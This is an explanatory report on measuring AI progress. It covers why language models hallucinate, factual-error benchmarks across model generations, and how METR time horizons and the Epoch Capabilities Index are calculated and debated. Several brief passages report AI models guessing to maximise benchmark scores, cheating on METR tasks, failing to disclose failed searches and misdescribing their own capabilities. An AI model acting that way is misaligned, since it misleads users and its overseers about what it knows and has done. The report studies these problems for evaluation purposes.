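The bound holds because both kinds of mistake by the judge affect what the model writes. If the judge accepts a falsehood, the model gives it too much probability and will sometimes write it. If the judge rejects a truth, the model gives it too little probability, and most of the remainder goes to falsehoods because there are many more of them. A question about someone's birthday, for example, has one right answer and 364 wrong ones. A model that misjudges 10 per cent of statements about birthdays should therefore write false ones at least 20 per cent of the time, less a small correction.

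For facts without a pattern, the paper also gives a minimum error rate, which is roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. This is based on an estimate by Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species she saw only once, there is about a 20 per cent chance that the next bird will belong to a species she hasn't seen. Likewise, if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem subtracts correction terms, which come to about two percentage points for birthdays if there are 100 million training examples.

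Both bounds assume that the model is *calibrated*, meaning roughly that its probabilities match how often things occur in the text it learned from. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration, since a badly calibrated model could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities. A base model could avoid falsehoods by always replying "I don't know", but it would then predict text very badly.

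The meaning of "hallucination" varies even within this line of theory. Kalai and Santosh Vempala's 2024 version defined truth only by the training documents. As *Innovation* (2026) explains, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates in that framework if and only if it produces statements that Wikipedia doesn't contain, so a correct new discovery would count as a hallucination. The 2025 paper applies its bound to plausible falsehoods, which is much closer to the ordinary meaning.

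Some false answers are not caused by missing facts. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out letter by letter and counted one D. The two models probably had similar training data, so Kalai and colleagues attribute the difference to R1 being a better model for this task.

Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A program with a database of known answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to everything else. Its use would be limited, but it shows that a system can answer questions without inventing anything. It relies on *abstention*, which means saying that it does not know instead of guessing. Post-training could teach models to abstain, so the researchers also had to explain why models still guess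 so often.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, so a guess never scores worse than "I don't know". Someone who guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while someone who admits ignorance has none. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The other gave partial credit, but might still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained a hallucination. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests are therefore training them to guess rather than answer "I don't know".

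OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the paper, illustrates this with SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model o4-mini got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong, and abstained on 1 per cent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong, and abstained on 52 per cent. Ranking the models by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead, even though it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Deducting a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer would reverse the order.

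Kalai and colleagues propose that each test question should state a confidence threshold, *t*. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If a model has probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a threshold of 50 per cent, 3 points at 75 per cent (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3) and 9 points at 90 per cent. At the 75 per cent threshold, a model that is 60 per cent sure loses 0.6 points on average by answering, and one that is 80 per cent sure gains 0.2. Ordinary grading corresponds to a threshold of zero.

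If SimpleQA deducted one point for each wrong answer, o4-mini would score −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4. A program that answered "I don't know" to every question would score higher than both, at 0.

The scheme works only if models can estimate how likely they are to be right, and some evidence suggests they can. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which models' internal activity helped to predict whether their answers were correct. They also reproduce an OpenAI chart showing that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, a form of post-training based on rewards, but less closely afterwards. This fits the idea that wrong incentives, one of the fixable causes of failure, are partly to blame. But the argument shows only that grading gives models an incentive to guess. It doesn't measure how much of the hallucination in real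 products comes from grading, and OpenAI itself writes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations.

### What the impossibility proof covers

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) proves that no language model can be free of hallucination, whatever its design, training data or prompts. The paper represents the truth as a function that a computer could calculate and that gives exactly one correct answer to every possible question. It defines hallucination as giving a different answer from that function to even one question.

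The proof starts with a numbered list of models, including each model at every stage of its training, and a numbered list of questions. It defines the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong about at least one question. Georg Cantor used this technique, called *diagonalisation*, to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. In a stronger version of the proof, the correct answer to question *n* differs from the answers of models 1 through *n*, so every model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

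The proof defines the correct answers to contradict the models, so it shows that no model can be right for every possible set of correct answers. It doesn't show that any model must be wrong about the boiling point of water, or about anything else that people actually ask, and it doesn't give an error rate for such questions. It applies equally to every computer program that takes a question and returns an answer, including those in the pocket calculators people rely on.

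The definition also allows each question only one correct answer, so a model that says "I don't know" counts as hallucinating unless that happens to be the answer. This is why Xu and colleagues can call hallucination inevitable while OpenAI says it isn't, since models can abstain. They agree that no model can know everything, but disagree about whether to call an admission of ignorance a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues accept that AI can't escape the limits of computation. A model asked to decrypt a message that no computer could decrypt in a reasonable time can still truthfully say that it doesn't know.

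Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but deny that it explains the problems people have with language models in practice. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, gives the theorem more weight because it implies that no model can fully correct itself and that outside aids such as document search and human checking will always be needed. But he also sees the practical aim as reducing and managing hallucination, which assumes that the rate can fall.

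### Measurements of factual error

The hallucination rate has not fallen steadily. In 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reported that its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, declined to answer more often than its GPT-4o models. OpenAI suggested that they might be using their reasoning to recognise questions they couldn't answer. But o3, a reasoning model released in April 2025, hallucinated on about 33 per cent of PersonQA, OpenAI's test of facts about people, according to The Day After AI's *ChatGPT 5.1 vs Rivals*. That was a higher rate than o1's, though extending the earlier trend would have predicted a lower one.

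The increase didn't last. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart published with GPT-5, compares models on real ChatGPT requests. OpenAI's o3 made at least one major false claim in 22.0 per cent of its responses, slightly more than the older GPT-4o, at 20.6 per cent. The reasoning version of GPT-5 did so in 4.8 per cent. Its responses contained nearly as many correct claims as o3's, 7.2 on average compared with 7.7, so it did not get its lower error rate by saying much less.

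AA-Omniscience, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025, allows comparisons over a longer period. It asks difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This is Kalai and colleagues' grading rule with a threshold of 50 per cent. At launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models scored slightly above zero.

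The test's *hallucination rate* is the share of false answers among the questions that a model did not get right, with abstentions and partial answers making up the rest. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, tested in November 2025, got 53 per cent of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 88 per cent. It therefore gave false answers to about 41 per cent of all questions, not 88 per cent, because the rate applies only to the 47 per cent that it did not get right.

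The table shows both measures. The rate for GPT-5.1 comes from Mr. Branding (2025), a blog that lists the firm's results. GPT-5.5's accuracy comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, and its rate comes from CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026*. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) covers the last two models. Figures marked "about" are estimates based on the overall scores. The estimates for Astra and Sol assume that Astra scored about 43 at its maximum reasoning setting, as it did at a slightly lower one.

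| Model | Test version and period | Right | Hallucination rate | False answers, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | v1, late 2025 | 53% | 88% | about 41% |
| GPT-5.1 | v1, late 2025 | about 34% | 51% | about 34% |
| GPT-5.5 | v1, spring 2026 | 57% | 86% | about 37% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | v1, September 2026 | about 58% | 92% | about 39% |
| GPT-6 Astra | v1, September 2026 | about 62% | 51% | about 19% |
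| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1, autumn 2026 | 68% | about 69% | about 22% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1, autumn 2026 | about 59% | 11% | about 5% |

The hallucination rate of OpenAI's models rose for most of a year and then returned to where it had started. GPT-5.1 and Astra have the same rate, but Astra gets far more questions right, so its false answers make up about a fifth of all questions, compared with a third for GPT-5.1. The rate covers only the questions a model doesn't get right, so it can stay the same, or even rise, while the model becomes more reliable overall.

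Google's models, by contrast, reduced their false answers mostly by abstaining. Between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Carbon, false answers fell from about 41 per cent of all questions to about 5 per cent, while accuracy rose by only about six percentage points. Gemini 3 Pro gave no answer, or only a partial one, to about 6 per cent of the questions, and Carbon did so for more than a third. A model can therefore produce far fewer falsehoods without knowing much more.

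The test changed between the two Gemini results. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed the questions that most models were getting right, and the scores of most models fell although the models had not changed. This makes it harder to say exactly how much Google improved, but removing easy questions should have raised the share of false answers, not lowered it. The improvement is also unlikely to come from memorised answers, because across 86 models, overall scores on published questions differed from those on private questions by an average of only 0.2 points.

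A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model knows much. According to Artificial Analysis, the lowest rate on the old version in autumn 2026 was 1 per cent, achieved by MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. It must have abstained or given only a partial answer on nearly every question it didn't get right. OpenAI points out that it can be easier for a small model to recognise its limits. A model that has learned no Māori can simply say so, while one that knows a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

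The choice between a knowledgeable model and a cautious one depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Out of a hundred questions, Claude Fable 5.1 gets about nine more right than Carbon, but also about seventeen more wrong. Carbon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

### OpenAI's 4.2 per cent

OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model a score of 4.2 per cent on an "internal hallucination benchmark", against 12.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis gives Astra 51 per cent and Sol 92 per cent. The figures differ so much partly because the tests seem to measure different things. OpenAI lists its benchmark under alignment, next to tests of whether the model respects restrictions. The same page reports that Astra is a third as likely as Sol to misdescribe its own capabilities, which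 is almost exactly the ratio of 4.2 to 12.2. The benchmark therefore probably measures false claims the model makes about itself, such as having access to a tool, rather than errors about birthdays or case law, though OpenAI doesn't say so.

The figures also changed on the day of the launch. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page. The first copies had 4.2 and 12.2 per cent. A copy from a few hours later had 2 and 9.4 per cent, which raised Astra's advantage from threefold to nearly fivefold. OpenAI had restored the original numbers by the following evening. It said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the test run. Variation of that size would be about as large as Astra's whole score.

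Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that OpenAI's technical documentation did not give the number of questions in the test. Without that number, nobody outside the company can calculate the margin of error. Artificial Analysis also found that Astra hallucinated less than Sol, on a test that OpenAI did not run, so the direction of the change is more credible than its size.

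Other OpenAI figures cover factual errors but come from deliberately difficult cases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol when the company re-ran conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) tests the August version of Sol for ChatGPT on three sets of prompts: requests that depend heavily on facts, conversations that users had flagged, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. Sol made roughly 60 per cent fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three. Both documents warn that the absolute rates don't represent ordinary use.

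In contrast to that 60 per cent improvement, the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience rose from 86 per cent for GPT-5.5 to 92 per cent for Sol. The two comparisons use different versions of the models and different questions. AA-Omniscience asks difficult questions and measures how often a model makes up an answer when it lacks the correct one. OpenAI's test measures errors across whole responses to chat requests, which also contain claims that the model gets right.

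### Search tools and Vectara's harder test

A model that can search the web does not need to have memorised a rare fact, so search should help most with the errors that pretraining makes likely. But search doesn't eliminate hallucination. The models in OpenAI's chart of ChatGPT requests all had web access, yet 4.5 per cent of the claims made by the reasoning version of GPT-5 were still false, as were 12.7 per cent of o3's and 12.9 per cent of GPT-4o's.

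When search fails, the model has to disclose the failure. OpenAI tested this by giving models tasks that would normally require a search while the search tool was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol failed to disclose the problem ten times as often as Astra. Some questions have no answer on the web, and the only honest response is to decline to answer them.

Even when a search succeeds, the model has to report accurately what it found. The company Vectara measures this by giving models documents to summarise and checking whether the summaries contain anything the documents do not. Summarising accurately is a different skill from knowing when to abstain. CodingFleet notes that Claude Opus 4.7 does well on AA-Omniscience but adds unsupported material to 12.0 per cent of its summaries, more than most comparable models do.

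Vectara's results also show how a change of test can look like a change in the models. In late 2025, The Day After AI listed hallucination rates of about 0.6 per cent for the best model and 1.4 per cent for GPT-5, apparently from Vectara's original test. Vectara then moved to a harder test, with more than 7,700 documents from law, medicine, finance and education, on which CodingFleet lists 9.3 per cent for GPT-5.5. The second OpenAI figure is more than six times the first, and they are less than a year apart, but GPT-5.5 could still hallucinate less than GPT-5. Nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the documents without running the same model on both tests. The fall in the early figures to around 1 per cent does not show that summarising was solved either, since longer or more technical documents could still cause errors.

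### When an error rate is tolerable

The confidence rule for exams can also guide the use of AI. If a wrong answer does *c* times as much harm as a right answer does good, an answer is worth having only when its chance of being right exceeds c/(1 + c). For someone collecting ideas for a company name, a bad suggestion might do only a tenth as much harm as a good one does good, so a 10 per cent chance of a good one is enough. If a wrong drug dose does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, the model should abstain unless it is more than 99 per cent sure. The same error rate can therefore be tolerable in one use and unacceptable in another, and Kalai and colleagues concede that no general benchmark could set penalties to match every case.

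A high error rate can be tolerable if the output is easy to check. A programmer can run a piece of code to see whether it works, and a reader can follow a link to see whether it supports a claim. Checking a long legal document for one invented precedent takes much more effort. In its version of a benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey, Artificial Analysis now gives no credit to a document that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement.

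A long document needs a very low error rate per claim to contain no falsehoods. If each claim in a report has a 99 per cent chance of being true, and the errors are independent, a report with 100 claims has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one falsehood. As people give AI longer tasks, the share of documents containing an error may rise even if the error rate per claim falls.

The total harm can grow for a similar reason, because the number of false answers is the error rate multiplied by the number of answers. If the rate falls from 12.2 to 4.2 per cent and people ask three times as many questions, they receive slightly more false answers than before. People may also check less as models improve, since someone who has not found an error for weeks may stop looking. Suppose that a model gives a million answers, 10 per cent of them false, and that users catch nine out of ten of the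 false ones, leaving 10,000 uncaught errors. If its successor gives five million answers, only 3 per cent of them false, but users catch only half of the false ones, 75,000 errors go uncaught. In this invented example, each answer is also more likely to mislead someone, because the decline in checking outweighs the improvement in the model.

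## Choosing a measure whose trend means something

Percentage scores can show that one model does better than another, but they are hard to extrapolate. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose by an average of 6.6 percentage points a month to reach 97.6 per cent. Three more months at that rate would have taken it to 117 per cent. No score can pass 100 per cent, so progress on any benchmark must appear to slow as models approach the top, even if they are improving as fast as before. A benchmark reaches *saturation* when systems score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them.

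Researchers then write a harder test, whose scores aren't comparable with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that researchers therefore can't draw a long trend line. In 2025 nobody could forecast benchmark scores for the models of 2027, because tests hard enough for them didn't exist yet.

Equal increases in a score are not always equal gains. Going from 50 to 51 per cent removes one error in fifty, while going from 98 to 99 per cent removes half the errors. Which increase matters more depends on the use. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, suggests that an autopilot may be useless until its success rate is within a fraction of a per cent of perfect, whereas a system that made scientific breakthroughs would be transformative at any success rate above zero.

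### METR's time horizon, step by step

In March 2025, METR introduced the *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI system can complete at a given success rate, usually 50 per cent. Task length is measured by how long the work takes a skilled human. The measure has no built-in maximum, because a task can always be longer.

The version METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The 66 shortest take a person up to 30 seconds, and none takes more than 30 hours. Each task is self-contained, and a computer can score the result. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure.

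METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate.

Each model then attempts every task several times, using software that gives it tools. METR looks for attempts in which the model cheated, corrects their scores and records every attempt as a success or a failure.

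Models succeed less often as tasks get longer. METR fits an S-shaped curve to each model's success rate against the logarithm of task length:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent horizon is simply *h*. Setting the probability to 0.8 and solving for *t* gives the other figure that METR reports:

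80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Suppose that *h* is two hours and *β* is 1. The model then has a 50 per cent chance of completing a two-hour task, an 80 per cent chance on a 30-minute task and a 20 per cent chance on an eight-hour task. If *β* is 0.5, the success rate falls more gradually as tasks get longer, and the 80 per cent horizon is only seven and a half minutes. The gap can also be wide for real models. In February 2026, METR measured a 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and an 80 per cent horizon of about 70 minutes.

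METR plots the time horizons of the leading models against their release dates and works out the doubling time from the slope. It calculates the horizons without using the release dates, so the horizon formula doesn't build in exponential growth.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, though readers often mistake it for how long the model works. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success at that length also doesn't apply to every task. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A developer can't lengthen the horizon by stringing short tasks together. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task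 done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up.

### How the ECI combines benchmarks

Epoch AI calls its combined scale of benchmark results the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It covers around 200 models and 50 benchmarks, though most models have taken only a minority of the tests. Lewis gives the formula, which for most benchmarks amounts to

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

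*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If *α* is 1, a model two units above a benchmark's difficulty should score 88 per cent and a model one unit below it should score 27 per cent, so models with those scores are three units apart. A percentage point near either end of the scale represents a larger difference in capability than one near the middle. Rising from 50 to 73 per cent takes one unit of capability, and so does rising from 88 to 95.

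Nobody knows *C*, *D* or *α* beforehand, so a computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores together. Two models can therefore get comparable scores without having taken the same test, as long as other models' results link the tests they did take. This lets the ECI continue after any one benchmark saturates.

The zero point and unit size of Epoch AI's scale are arbitrary. GPT-5's score went from 2.7 to 150 only because Epoch AI changed the scale. A model that scores 165 therefore can't be called 10 per cent more capable than GPT-5.

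METR's formula is nearly the same as Epoch AI's. The main difference is that METR bases a task's difficulty on how long people need to complete it, while Epoch AI infers a benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores. A model's ECI score rises roughly in line with the logarithm of its time horizon, so a fairly straight line on an ECI chart and a steep exponential curve on a chart of time horizons in hours can represent the same progress.

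### How far the results depend on the tasks

A model's horizon can change when the tasks change, even if the model stays the same. In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or models could easily cheat. It then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table gives some of the results in minutes, with confidence intervals in brackets.

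| Model | 170 tasks | 228 tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

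On the new tasks, the older models had shorter horizons and the newer models had longer ones, which made the trend steeper. The doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, raising the yearly growth factor from 4.6 to 6.9. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon more than 50 per cent longer than the first version's on the old tasks, but practically the same horizon on the new ones.

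The new doubling time lies within the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. This is only mildly reassuring, because the interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share most of their tasks. The starting date matters even more. On the enlarged suite, METR got a doubling time of 89 days counting from 2024 and 196 days counting from 2019, though for the 2019 estimate it had to reuse its old figures for the three earliest models.

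The horizons of the newest models depend most on the longest tasks, which have the weakest data. The enlarged suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of them and estimated the other 26. In a later analysis for METR, Alexander Barry found that 80 per cent of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. With errors this large, many of the tasks that look longest are probably shorter than they seem, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. Using one method, Barry estimated that correcting for this would lower those horizons by around 30 per cent, but he couldn't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60 per cent.

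Opus 4.6 was close to the limit of what the suite could measure. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the confidence interval for its horizon as 5 to 66 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* says that METR first reported a horizon of about 14.5 hours, then lowered it to 12 in March 2026 after finding a mistake in its statistical model. Barry then recalculated the horizon without the tasks that METR had made public and got 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of that drop came from a handful of research-engineering tasks on which Opus 4.6 did exceptionally well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks.

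Barry also found that better results can lower a model's horizon. When he changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into successes, its 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80 per cent horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. The 50 per cent horizon fell because a few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, making it cross 50 per cent at a longer task length.

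METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. In May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks. A model that strong fails too few of the tasks for METR to tell where its success rate starts to fall.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* shows how much the missing long tasks can change an estimate, though it uses a different measure, the length of task that Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. The first estimate was 150 minutes. Adding ten imaginary benchmarks of 2 to 96 hours, and assuming that Astra would fail them completely, reduced it to about 19 minutes.

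Real long tasks take a lot of work to make. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* writes that METR's incomplete set of human times for its longer tasks took several researcher-years to collect, and expects the difficulty to grow exponentially with task length.

### The November 2026 figures

On 20 November 2026, METR published results on new, harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and found that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers.

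A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is shorter than the 131 days METR calculated in January for the period since 2023, but longer than the 89 days it calculated for the period since 2024. The models and the tasks have both changed since January, so the fall from 131 to 110 days is weak evidence that progress has sped up.

The 27-hour horizon is also hard to compare with earlier ones. If the horizon had started at Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February and doubled every 3.6 months, it would have reached about 68 hours by November. But the 12-hour and 27-hour figures come from different tasks, and Barry's checks suggest that 12 hours was too high, so the shortfall doesn't show that progress slowed. Anyone estimating a growth rate should use horizons from a single suite rather than combine the latest figures from different suites.

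The update also included more open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but the 27-hour figure doesn't cover such work.

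### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time people need for a task makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They replaced the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a curve that could bend to fit the data.

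The curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that stretch, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

To check that their curve wasn't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly hid about a fifth of the task families and predicted the models' results on them. Their curve did better than the straight line on all twelve accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, around the GPT-4 generation. For the strongest models, the two methods gave nearly the same answers, so the flat stretch affects the history of the trend more than its recent figures.

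Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They calculated each model's general ability at the tasks without converting it into minutes, and after rescaling, the results matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. METR's figures may therefore be a good measure of ability at software tasks even where the minutes are wrong.

The finding matters more for extrapolation. METR's data stop at 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relationship must stay straight beyond that. If month-long tasks are barely harder for AI than week-long ones, the horizon will rise sharply without much improvement in the models, but if month-long tasks are much harder, the horizon will stall while the models keep improving.

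### Whether AI capability has equal units

Lewis makes the broader objection that no measure of AI capability has equal units in the way that temperature does, where a rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at mathematics, but it would be absurd to call her 50 per cent better.

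A score has to accurately measure its immediate target, such as the ability to answer benchmark questions, and that target has to correspond to what people care about. Both relationships can be loose for ranking models, but comparing the sizes of the gaps between models requires them to be almost exact.

The ECI's formula sets the size of the gaps between models' scores. A straight line cut off at both ends fits the benchmark data as well as the formula's S-shaped curve, but would space the models somewhat differently. Lewis considers this a minor problem. He worries more about the tests, because researchers design new benchmarks to separate the models available at the time. A cluster of tests sensitive to small differences could make ordinary progress look like a leap.

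He applies this to 2024, when the ECI and METR's horizons both began to rise faster. Their agreement may not be independent confirmation, because both measures were shifting at about that point from simpler tasks to ones that require many steps of reasoning, which suited the new reasoning models. By his calculation, benchmarks released from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier ones. He calls the case far from conclusive, since real acceleration would fit the same data. Still, claims about a change of pace depend on the measure's units staying equal. One such claim is the finding in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that Anthropic's version of the ECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025.

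Time horizons have a true zero and real multiples, but Lewis thinks that reading them as amounts of capability leads to silly conclusions. He uses horizons of 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. The increase of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's whole horizon, so on this reading one version update was a bigger advance than everything from the invention of the computer to Opus 4.5. He argues that the time people need grows exponentially as tasks get harder for them, so steady improvement in a model would produce exponential growth in its horizon.

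He is right about the sizes of the gaps, but many forecasts don't depend on them. For example, the date when a model will complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person a month is the same whether the chart shows hours, logarithms of hours or ECI points. A forecaster still has to choose a scale on which to draw the line, and straight lines on different scales can give different dates. The reason to choose the logarithm of hours is that past horizons have followed a fairly straight line on it, which can be true even if doublings aren't equal gains in intelligence.

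### Order, direction and rate

METR had already conceded some of these points. Its *Notes* include a January 2026 reply by Thomas Kwa to misinterpretations of the time horizon. In March, Barry called human time "a very imperfect proxy" for how hard a task is for a model. METR also says that an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI could automate all jobs, partly because METR's tasks are tidier than most real work. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across kinds of work.

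METR mainly defends the trend. It found similar exponential growth in other fields, though at different levels, and very similar trends at 50 and 80 per cent success. Barry tried about a dozen other ways of fitting the success curves. Reasonable choices lowered recent 50 per cent horizons by up to 35 per cent, but generally kept them within the published intervals.

None of these criticisms changes the direction of progress. The bottom of Opus 4.6's interval, 5 hours, is forty times the top of the interval for the November 2023 version of GPT-4, 7.5 minutes. The criticisms also don't change the order of models that are far apart, but the order is much less certain for models with close scores, such as GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, whose intervals overlap for most of their length.

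The rate can be estimated only as a range, and only for tasks like METR's. Since 2023 the doubling time has probably been between three and a half and five and a half months. Growing from a horizon of 27 hours to one working month, or about 167 hours, takes 2.6 doublings. If the trend continued, that would take nine or ten months at 3.6 months per doubling, or about fourteen months at METR's old figure of 165 days. If the true horizon today were only half of 27 hours, the date would be one doubling time later.

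## Telling continued growth from a plateau or a reversal

At the end of 2025, more than one kind of curve fit METR's time horizons. METR fitted a straight line on a logarithmic scale and found that the horizons were doubling at a steady rate. Three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania fitted an S-shaped curve to much the same data and found that growth had begun to slow in June 2025. Choosing between such curves requires knowing how they differ and how soon the data would show the difference.

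### How long different curves look alike

In the formulas below, *h* is the horizon at time *t*, *h₀* is its starting value and *d* is the initial doubling time.

| Growth | Formula | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | h = h₀ + at | Lengthens as h grows |
| Exponential | h = h₀ × 2^(t/d) | Stays the same |
| Faster than exponential (one version) | h = h₀ ÷ (1 − t/T)^k | Shrinks towards zero |
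| Sigmoid | h = K ÷ (1 + (K/h₀ − 1) × 2^(−t/d)) | Barely changes at first, then lengthens without limit |

The third curve reaches infinity at time *T*, like Heinz von Foerster's equation for world population. No real quantity can become infinite, so the formula can describe only part of a trend. *K* is the ceiling in the sigmoid.

The next table starts each curve at one hour and measures time in units of the initial doubling time. The linear series adds an hour at each step. In the last column, each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before.

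| Doubling times elapsed | Linear | Sigmoid, ceiling 100 hours | Sigmoid, ceiling 1,000 hours | Exponential | Faster than exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 7.5 | 7.9 | 8 | 10 |
| 6 | 7 | 39 | 60 | 64 | 415 |
| 9 | 10 | 84 | 339 | 512 | 3.8 million |

After three doubling times, the two sigmoids differ by 6 per cent, although one ceiling is ten times the other. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, so a measurement that imprecise could not tell them apart. After six doubling times, the lower sigmoid is at 39 hours, the higher one at 60 and the exponential at 64, and all three would still fit inside an interval that wide. After nine, the lower ceiling is obvious, but a forecaster could still mistake the higher sigmoid for an exponential.

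A sigmoid's growth rate falls in proportion to the room left below the ceiling. At any moment its doubling time is therefore

d ÷ (1 − h/K)

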